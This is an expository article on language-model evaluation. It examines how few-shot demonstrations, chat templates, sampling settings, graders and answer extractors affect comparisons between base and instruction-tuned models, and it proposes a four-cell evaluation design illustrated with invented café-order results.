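On hard mathematics problems, RLVR can improve accuracy by much more than supplying missing final answers would. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-4B-Base and its RLVR version the same prompt, which asked for a boxed answer. On 120 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, RLVR raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model gave no final answer in about 12% of its AIME outputs. If those outputs had included answers and been right as often as the rest, its accuracy would have risen only to about 11.4%.

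The researchers then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the RLVR model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. Replacing only about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. Opening with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain, much as "Okay" had helped the Olmo 3 base model. With the same opening, the later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points of accuracy. They also changed what the base model wrote between them, and the average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. Most of this added accuracy therefore came from how the solution developed, and little from where the answer appeared.

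### When demonstrations lower accuracy

Demonstrations can affect a model's reasoning as well as the format of its answer. This often hurts reasoning models, which write a long solution before they answer. DeepSeek left demonstrations out of its evaluations of the reasoning model R1 because they could lower the model's scores. Scores may drop because the usual demonstrations have short solutions written for older, weaker models.

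Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this idea with better demonstrations. For each test question, a search program selected similar problems from a collection of 114,000, with long solutions that R1 had written. The team tested three Qwen3 models and two smaller models trained on R1's solutions. On AIME 2025, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the drops were 1 to 5% with one demonstration and 4 to 8% with three. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the exact sizes of the drops on it are uncertain, but accuracy fell for all five models on both tests.

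The researchers describe an output as a reasoning trace $z$ followed by an answer $y$. With a question $x$ and demonstrations $D$,

$$p(y, z \mid x, D) = p(z \mid x, D)\; p(y \mid x, z, D).$$

The demonstrations can therefore affect the answer twice: once through the reasoning, and again when the model writes its conclusion.

Wang and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the model treats a similar question as the same question and copies steps from the demonstration. In their example, the demonstration formed two numbers as close together as possible from the digits 1 to 8, and it split the digits into groups that each summed to about 18. The test question was about divisibility by 22, and the model concluded that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18.

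The step they call a mistake is correct if the number uses each digit from 1 to 8 once. The digits then total 36, and the number is divisible by 11 only if its two alternating digit sums are equal. The example may show copying, but this step can't explain a wrong answer.

The second proposed cause is that the model fails to transfer a useful method. One demonstration listed every pair of neighboring items that a rule forbade. The test question was about a row of chairs in which no occupied chair could have two occupied neighbors, so the model should have listed the forbidden groups of three. Instead, it ruled out all neighboring pairs. This error could also be copying, since the demonstration's rule banned pairs.

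### Removing the examples before the answer

Wang and colleagues first tried a simple remedy. The model wrote its reasoning with a demonstration in the prompt, and the program then removed the demonstration before the model gave its answer. This worked better than ordinary one-shot prompting but not as well as using no demonstration. A fuller method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), has these steps:

1. The model compares the demonstration's question with the new one and notes what differs.
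2. It reads the demonstration's solution and extracts the methods that should still apply.
3. It solves the new question using these notes, without seeing the original solution.

An extended version, I2S+, also has the model criticize and revise its reasoning. The table compares both with methods that use no demonstrations. Majority voting takes the most common answer from several independent attempts.

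| Accuracy on AIME 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 42.0% | 50.0% | 36.0% |
| Majority of 3 | 46.7% | 51.3% | 39.3% |
| I2S | 48.0% | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| Majority of 32 | 52.0% | 62.0% | 44.7% |
| I2S+ | 51.3% | 60.0% | 42.7% |

I2S did better than a direct answer but used more computation. Wang and colleagues consider three votes a fair comparison for I2S and 32 votes a rough one for I2S+. I2S beat three votes by less than one AIME problem is worth, and I2S+ did slightly worse than 32 votes. On GPQA, I2S+ beat 32 votes for two of the three models. The method removes the harm from demonstrations, but these results are only weak evidence that the demonstrations themselves help.

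### Short and long worked examples

*Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared three styles of demonstration on GPQA Diamond. Minimal demonstrations had only a question and an answer, concise ones added a short solution written by a person, and explanatory ones had a long solution from a reasoning model. The researchers removed the answer options from the test questions, so the models had to produce the answers themselves.

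For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, accuracy fell with each added example in all three styles, and minimal demonstrations lowered it the most. If a model imitates an example that goes straight from question to answer, it may skip reasoning it needs. The results for three other models show that longer solutions don't necessarily fix the problem.

| Accuracy on open-ended GPQA | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-32B |
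|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 44.5% | 51.8% | 56.2% |
| Concise | 41.2% | 48.5% | 53.7% |
| Explanatory | 32.7% | 45.3% | 50.1% |

The drops with concise demonstrations amount to only five to seven of the 198 questions, so they could be partly chance. The drops with explanatory demonstrations are larger, at 6 to 12 percentage points.

Xiong and colleagues also used a language model to divide each solution into steps and identify which steps supported or contradicted others. Demonstrations made the reasoning branch less. For Qwen3-32B, the share of steps that linked to more than one later step fell from 84% without demonstrations to 53% with concise ones and 28% with explanatory ones. The average number of steps changed much less, from 19.0 without demonstrations to 15.6 with concise ones and 18.0 with explanatory ones. Shorter reasoning therefore can't explain why explanatory demonstrations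 did worst. Solutions with more branching tended to be more accurate, but this correlation doesn't prove that the loss of branching caused the errors.

The accuracy figures in these two studies don't separate wrong reasoning from unreadable or unfinished answers. Some of the decline could come from format errors, although demonstrations usually make answers easier to read.

### Which training stage is responsible?

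Neither study tested matching base models, so we can't tell which stage of training caused the drops in accuracy. The drops can happen without reinforcement learning on the tested model, because accuracy also fell for the R1-distilled models, which DeepSeek trained only with supervised learning on R1's solutions. The cause could be this supervised training, pretraining, or the difficulty of the questions.

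Base models can have a similar problem. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a base model, the quality and length of demonstrations substantially changed base models' scores on reasoning tests. On harder problems, demonstrations could limit how long the models reasoned, so the developers used prompts without them. This suggests that the harm can start before RLVR. But removing demonstrations isn't always better. Without them, two of the other base models, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse than the rest.

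*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) studies harmful examples in several model families but tests mostly tuned models. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows models through training, but it measures recall of information in the prompt, not the use of demonstrations. For OLMo 2, recall failures fell from 194 in 400 cases to 58 after supervised tuning, then to 49 after preference tuning and 48 after RLVR. In a separate run that applied reinforcement learning on code directly to an Olmo 3 base model, recall with ten items in the prompt fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. Reinforcement learning may therefore weaken a model's use of its prompt in some cases, but this was a single run on a different task. None of these studies can identify the training stage responsible, because none gives the same worked examples to a base model and to each later version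 of it.

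## Few-shot accuracy of base and tuned versions, and what a fair comparison holds fixed

To separate the effect of tuning from that of demonstrations, researchers have to test the base and tuned versions of a model both with and without demonstrations. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* with eight pairs of models, from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The two versions scored about the same on grade-school mathematics when given demonstrations, but most of the tuned models scored far below their base versions without them. However, the study treated the two kinds of model differently in several ways, which could account for much of the gap.

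### Eight pairs of models on GSM8K

The scores below are pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of 20 attempts was right.

| GSM8K, pass@20 | No demonstrations, base → tuned | Eight demonstrations, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 → 84.8 | 83.3 → 85.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 86.5 → 72.0 | 93.3 → 90.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 → 61.9 | 73.9 → 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 → 67.9 | 93.0 → 96.1 |
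| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 → 67.0 | 96.2 → 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 → 58.2 | 95.4 → 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 → 69.9 | 97.1 → 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 → 67.6 | 97.9 → 95.8 |

With eight demonstrations, the tuned version did better in four pairs and the base version in the other four, including the three largest. The average difference was half a point. Without demonstrations, the base version did better in seven of the eight pairs, and the average gap was 20 points.

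Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuning makes models more dependent on examples, but that probably isn't the full explanation. Without demonstrations, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8%, well above the tuned Kimi-K2, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters. With demonstrations, Kimi-K2 was ten points ahead. A trillion-parameter model is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic than one of the smallest models in use, so the scoring program probably failed to recognize many of Kimi-K2's correct answers when it had no demonstrations.

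The paper also concludes that demonstrations help both kinds of model. On GSM8K, they raised the scores of all eight tuned models but only four of the base models. The base versions of Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Kimi-K2 did slightly worse with demonstrations. Most base models were already close to the maximum score, so they had little to gain.

The results were also mixed on MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, where the few-shot prompt had only one example.

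| MedCalc, pass@20 | Base, no demonstration → one | Tuned, no demonstration → one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.7 → 52.1 | 30.4 → 57.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 61.9 → 44.8 | 39.3 → 43.7 |
| Llama3-3B | 62.1 → 46.4 | 28.9 → 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 → 72.4 | 56.8 → 67.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1 → 79.1 | 60.2 → 76.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.7 → 61.6 | 44.9 → 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.0 → 79.0 | 65.8 → 74.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 76.2 → 89.4 | 70.1 → 74.8 |

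Adding one example to the prompt raised the scores of six base models by 9 to 20 points and lowered those of the two 3-billion-parameter models by 16 to 17 points. With the example, the base version scored higher than the tuned version in every pair except the smallest.

### Repeated rows in the MedCalc results

The two large drops may not be real, because at least one of the zero-shot rows they start from is probably a mistake. The SmolLM3-3B and Llama3-3B base models have identical zero-shot scores, to two decimal places, in six of MedCalc's seven categories, and score 85.42 and 86.25 in the seventh. Two models from different developers would hardly ever agree this closely.

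Another row appears twice. The Qwen3-0.6B base model with one example has the same scores in all seven categories as the Qwen3-8B base model with no examples. If the smaller model's row is wrong, then so are its gain from the example and the only result in which a tuned model beat its base version with an example. The other rows are not duplicated in this way, and they still favor the base models.

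### Twenty varied attempts against twenty similar ones

Munjal and colleagues generated the 20 attempts in different ways. For base models they used chain-of-thought decoding, which takes the 20 most likely first tokens and continues from each with greedy decoding, so every attempt opens differently. The opening can matter a lot, as "Okay" did for Olmo-3-7B.

The tuned models sampled their 20 attempts at a temperature of 0.05. Lower temperatures favor the most likely token more strongly. At 0.05, a token that is 1.2 times as likely as another becomes $1.2^{20} \approx 38$ times as likely. The attempts would therefore have been nearly the same, and a tuned model that made a mistake in one attempt would usually have repeated it in all 20.

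Pass@20 rewards variety. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@20} = 1 - (1-p)^{20}.$$

A pass@20 score of 95.4%, like that of the Llama3-70B base model with demonstrations, requires a $p$ of only about 14%, so a model could get this score even if 86% of its outputs were wrong or unreadable. The true share is probably lower, because problems differ in difficulty and attempts are not fully independent. But pass@20 can still hide frequent format errors when a model's outputs vary. It hides far fewer when all 20 outputs are alike, because the score is then close to $p$.

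Luck may also have helped the base models on MedCalc. The zero-shot base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 93.3% in the diagnosis category, against 60.0% for the tuned version, but only 5.0% on calculations with dates. Many diagnostic scores are small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts can easily include the right one, while dates are much harder to guess.

Answer extraction also differed. For base models, a second language model (the small Qwen3-0.6B) extracted only the first final answer from each output, so base models weren't penalized for going on to write further questions. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and their answer in separate JSON fields, although a program repaired minor formatting errors such as a missing bracket.

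Munjal and colleagues chose this design to test whether base models could match tuned ones when given a stronger sampling method. They leave testing the tuned models with the same method to future work. Their results show that large base models can produce correct answers to most of these problems, but the differences between versions combine the effects of tuning, sampling and extraction.

### When demonstrations only help the extractor

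*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested only tuned models and traced a similar zero-shot deficit to the scoring program. The prompts asked for the final answer in a box, but the standard GSM8K scoring in two open evaluation frameworks takes the last number in the output, and it often misjudged the boxed answers. Under that scoring, eight demonstrations improved accuracy. After the researchers changed the program to read the box, the zero-shot prompt did better than all the few-shot ones.

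They then replaced more and more of the demonstrations' text with "xxx" to find out what had helped. Scores fell, but a prompt that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still did better than no demonstrations. Removing that phrase too eliminated the benefit. For recent tuned models, the demonstrations mostly showed where to write the answer. Older or weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, gained from demonstrations even under the corrected scoring, so the demonstrations seem to have helped them with the mathematics as well.

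The same thing may have happened to Munjal and colleagues' tuned models, whose scores rose by 18 to 33 points with demonstrations in all but the smallest case. Their prompt asked for JSON rather than a box, so the exact fault would be different. For instance, an answer field containing "18 dollars" instead of "18" could fail a strict comparison. The share of zero-shot outputs that the program could read would settle the question, but the paper reports only the final scores.

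### Two graders, two gaps

A grader checks whether an extracted answer matches the key, which is difficult for competition mathematics because one value can be written in many ways. Munjal and colleagues scored the MATH-500 outputs with both a standard grader and Math-Verify.

| MATH-500, pass@20 | Standard grader, base → tuned | Gap | Math-Verify, base → tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 → 73.4 | −12.4 | 83.0 → 83.0 | 0.0 |
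| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 → 78.0 | −10.8 | 85.2 → 84.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 52.6 → 59.8 | +7.2 | 53.2 → 56.8 | +3.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 → 94.2 | +0.4 | 89.0 → 88.6 | −0.4 |

For Qwen3-14B, the second grader raised the tuned model's score by 6.4 points and lowered the base model's by 3.6, which removed nearly all of the gap between them. Neither grader is consistently more lenient, so the higher score isn't necessarily the true one. In a manual check, Math-Verify rejected the answer 1/4 because it was written with a different typesetting command from the one in the key. Both graders rejected "C" without brackets where the key had the letter in brackets.

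The choice of grader affects another of the paper's conclusions. The tuned models did much worse on Math-Perturb Hard, which alters MATH problems so that the familiar method no longer works. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign of weak generalization. Qwen3-14B fell from 78.0% to 39.8% with the standard grader, but from 84.4% to 68.1% with Math-Verify, less than half as large a drop. The test also included only tuned models, so the results can't establish that tuning caused the weakness.

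### Demonstrations as a substitute for tuning

If demonstrations and tuning both teach a model how to present its answers, one might replace the other. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used URIAL, an existing prompt that gives a base model a set of rules and three example answers in the style of a chat assistant. They evaluated it on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates, from 1 to 10, a model's replies to a question and a follow-up.

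The tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs. On the opening question the gap was often small, and two base models, Llama-2-70B and the first Mistral-7B, beat their tuned versions. Base models did much worse on the follow-up. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the opening question and 5.04 on the follow-up, while the tuned version scored 8.96 and 9.03. URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions, which seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers extended the three examples to two turns each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

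Much of URIAL's apparent benefit came from how its developers generated text. They always took the most likely token, with a penalty for repeating earlier ones. Under these settings, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with them. At higher temperatures, the base model scored much lower without examples. The tuned model scored about the same under all the settings, so tuning would look more useful in a comparison at a high temperature than in one at temperature zero.

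Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and tuning on equal data, using the same examples as either demonstrations or training data. On the opening question, the two methods did equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, demonstrations were better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed at least 2,000 to catch up. Tuning was better on the follow-up question, where adding more single-turn demonstrations made the base models worse. Demonstrations in a prompt can therefore replace a small tuning set, but mainly for requests that resemble them.

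Later classification studies favor tuned models more clearly. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) gave base and tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models 32 demonstrations for detecting illicit promotion, and the tuned version did better in all three families. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models sort bank customers' requests into 77 categories. Base models performed poorly even with very long prompts, so the main experiments used only tuned ones. Neither result separates choosing the wrong category from writing the answer in an unreadable form, and with 77 labels there are many ways to get the form wrong.

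### Does a base model's score predict its tuned version's?

In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on 37 tasks. They tested the tuned models without demonstrations and the base models on the same test tasks with demonstrations. The two sets of scores had a significant rank correlation, and tasks that were easy for the base model were usually easy for the tuned one. On a group of reasoning tasks unlike those in the tuning data, the tuned models solved none that the base models couldn't solve from examples. The researchers conclude that pretraining limits what both base and tuned models can do.

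Format errors probably had little effect on this result, because each answer was matched to the option closest in meaning and didn't have to match it exactly. But a rank correlation doesn't measure how much tuning helps, since it would be perfect even if tuning added 20 points on every task. Any two competent models would also probably show some correlation, because some tasks are harder than others and a yes-or-no question is easier to guess than one with five options.

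A newer study, *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of task difficulty by looking at one benchmark at a time. The team pretrained small models on nine different data mixtures, tuned them all on the same instructions, and checked whether the mixtures that were best before tuning were still best afterwards. The correlation between scores before and after tuning averaged 0.49 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.59 for those with 1 billion. On some language-understanding benchmarks it was close to zero or negative, including −0.34 on MNLI for the smaller models. With only nine mixtures, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the averages are more reliable than the individual figures. The averages suggest that a base model's score is a moderate guide to its tuned version's score, but the tuned version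 still needs to be tested.

### What the chat template does to a few-shot score

A tuned model's score also depends on whether its prompt uses the chat template. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user tanliboy asked why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 76.95 on GSM8K when its developer, Meta, had reported 84.5. The replies led to a series of runs with the same model. Of the two answer extractors, the strict one accepts an answer only in the prescribed form, while the flexible one looks for a number anywhere in the output.

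| Demonstrations | Chat template | Prompt wording | Flexible score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | Standard | 76.95 | 75.21 |
| 8 | No | Standard | 77.79 | 76.72 |
| 5 | Yes, alternating turns | Standard | 82.34 | 79.68 |
| 8 | Yes, alternating turns | Meta's style | 85.44 | 85.14 |

Going from five demonstrations to eight changed the flexible score by less than one point, which is within the margin of error. The template added 5.4 points with the same five examples. Switching to Meta's style of prompt and adding three more demonstrations then raised the flexible score by another 3.1 points and the strict score by 5.5. The strict score rose by more because the model now almost always wrote its answer in the prescribed form. In total, the same model's strict score rose by ten points, more than the effect of tuning in any of Munjal and colleagues' eight-shot comparisons.

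The template effect combines several changes because lm-evaluation-harness, the program used for these runs, also puts the demonstrations in alternating turns by default when it applies a template. An extra run with the template and all the demonstrations in one turn would show how much each change contributes. The program can also write the first words of the model's reply, such as "The answer is:". These words go after the marker that opens the model's turn if there is a template, and at the end of the prompt if there isn't.

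A template doesn't always help. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), it lowered accuracy on all six models tested, usually substantially. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found a small benefit when models had to predict where a story character, who may not know that an object has been moved, would look for it. Base and tuned models first completed the same unfinished sentence, then the 21 tuned models were tested again with a question in their own templates. The tuned models' average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, but the highest score came from the unfinished sentence.

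*LLM DNA* (2025) argues that a shared plain prompt is fairer because its method for tracing which models descend from which worked 1 to 3% better without chat templates. That is a good reason to omit templates when looking for similarities between models, but it doesn't show which prompt measures ability better. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), the tuned Qwen2.5 models beat their base versions with both a plain prompt and a chat template, although the template made the lead much larger for two of the sizes. Running both prompts shows whether a conclusion depends on which one is used.

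Even a shared prompt may happen to suit one model better than another. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between demonstrations can shift accuracy by 30 points. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, tested four tuned models with five output formats. The choice of format moved Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy by an average of 2.4 points and Phi-4's by 76. When the prompt asked for JSON, Phi-4 opened 85% of its outputs with the backticks that begin a code block, and the extractor could read only 2.8% of them. Mehta also limited outputs to 24 tokens, so some may have been cut off before the answer was complete.

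### A design with four cells

A fair comparison needs at least four sets of outputs, from the base and tuned models, each with and without demonstrations. All four prompts should contain the same instruction, so that zero-shot and few-shot prompts differ only in the demonstrations. In the café example, the instruction would describe the till's layout in words.

The base model receives these prompts as plain text. The tuned model receives them twice, once as plain text and once in its chat template, which makes six runs in total. The plain-text runs show the effect of tuning when the input is identical, and the template runs show what a user of the tuned model would get. If the better version differs between the two formats, the evaluator should report both results.

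Temperature, the number of attempts and the token limit should be the same in every run. Base models are more sensitive to temperature, so the test is worth repeating at zero and at one higher value. The token limit should be high enough that few outputs reach it. The evaluator should save the full outputs and apply any stop string afterwards, identically for both models.

Two extractors should then score every output, as in Lyu's study of reinforcement learning, and the evaluator should count each type of format error. The table shows invented results for 1,000 café orders, with the same kind of prompt for both models. The strict extractor accepts an output only if it is a correctly formatted list and nothing else. The lenient one also accepts lists that are inside longer outputs or have small layout faults. The table counts each output that the strict extractor rejects under its main error.

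| | Strict score | Lenient score | Run-ons | Added text | Broken structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no demonstrations | 15% | 55% | 520 | 80 | 200 |
| Base, three demonstrations | 68% | 76% | 110 | 5 | 35 |
| Tuned, no demonstrations | 48% | 76% | 5 | 300 | 95 |
| Tuned, three demonstrations | 78% | 80% | 5 | 30 | 15 |

Let $S_{B0}$ and $S_{B3}$ be the base model's strict scores with zero and three demonstrations, and $S_{T0}$ and $S_{T3}$ the tuned model's. The effect of tuning is

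$$S_{T0} - S_{B0} = 33 \text{ points without demonstrations}, \qquad S_{T3} - S_{B3} = 10 \text{ points with them}.$$

Demonstrations raise accuracy by 53 points for the base model and 30 for the tuned one. Tuning adds 23 points less when the prompt already has demonstrations, so in this example their benefits partly overlap.

An evaluator with only two of the cells could reach the opposite conclusion. ListQA gave demonstrations to the base models but not to the tuned ones, and so did Bigoulaeva and colleagues. Here, that comparison would put the base model at 68% and the tuned model at 48%, so tuning would appear to lower accuracy by 20 points. That gap is the 53 points that demonstrations add to the base model minus the 33 that tuning adds without demonstrations.

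Under lenient scoring, tuning adds 21 points without demonstrations and 4 with them, compared with 33 and 10 under strict scoring, so format accounts for 12 and 6 points of the strict gains. Demonstrations add 30 points to the tuned model's strict score but only 4 to its lenient score. They mainly make its answers easier to parse, as they did for the recent models in Cheng and colleagues' GSM8K tests.

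Neither score shows how tuning changes the kinds of errors. Without demonstrations, tuning nearly eliminates run-ons but raises the number of outputs with added text from 80 to 300. Demonstrations then remove most of the added text. The total number of rejected outputs, which falls from 800 to 400, does not show that the tuned model needed a different remedy.

The evaluator should also compare the versions under each demonstration order. When Cheng and colleagues tested the tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it made 183 errors without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 problems wrong both times. The demonstrations changed the outcome on 183 of the 1,319 problems but barely changed the accuracy. With that many outcomes changing, chance alone could produce an accuracy difference of about two percentage points.

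The choice and order of the demonstrations also cause random variation in accuracy. Upasani and colleagues found that shuffling the same demonstrations changed accuracy by 2 to 3%, so each few-shot score should be an average over several orders. Averaging over models can hide differences between them. In Lim and Lim's tests, three demonstrations raised the share of allowed labels for only 12 of the 20 tuned models.

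Changing the stop rule could also alter the café test's result. Suppose the program cut every output at the next "Order:", and 70 of the base model's 110 few-shot run-ons began with a correct list. The base model's strict score would rise from 68% to 75%, while the tuned model's would barely change. The measured few-shot effect of tuning would then shrink from 10 points to about 3, even though each model had written the same text as before.
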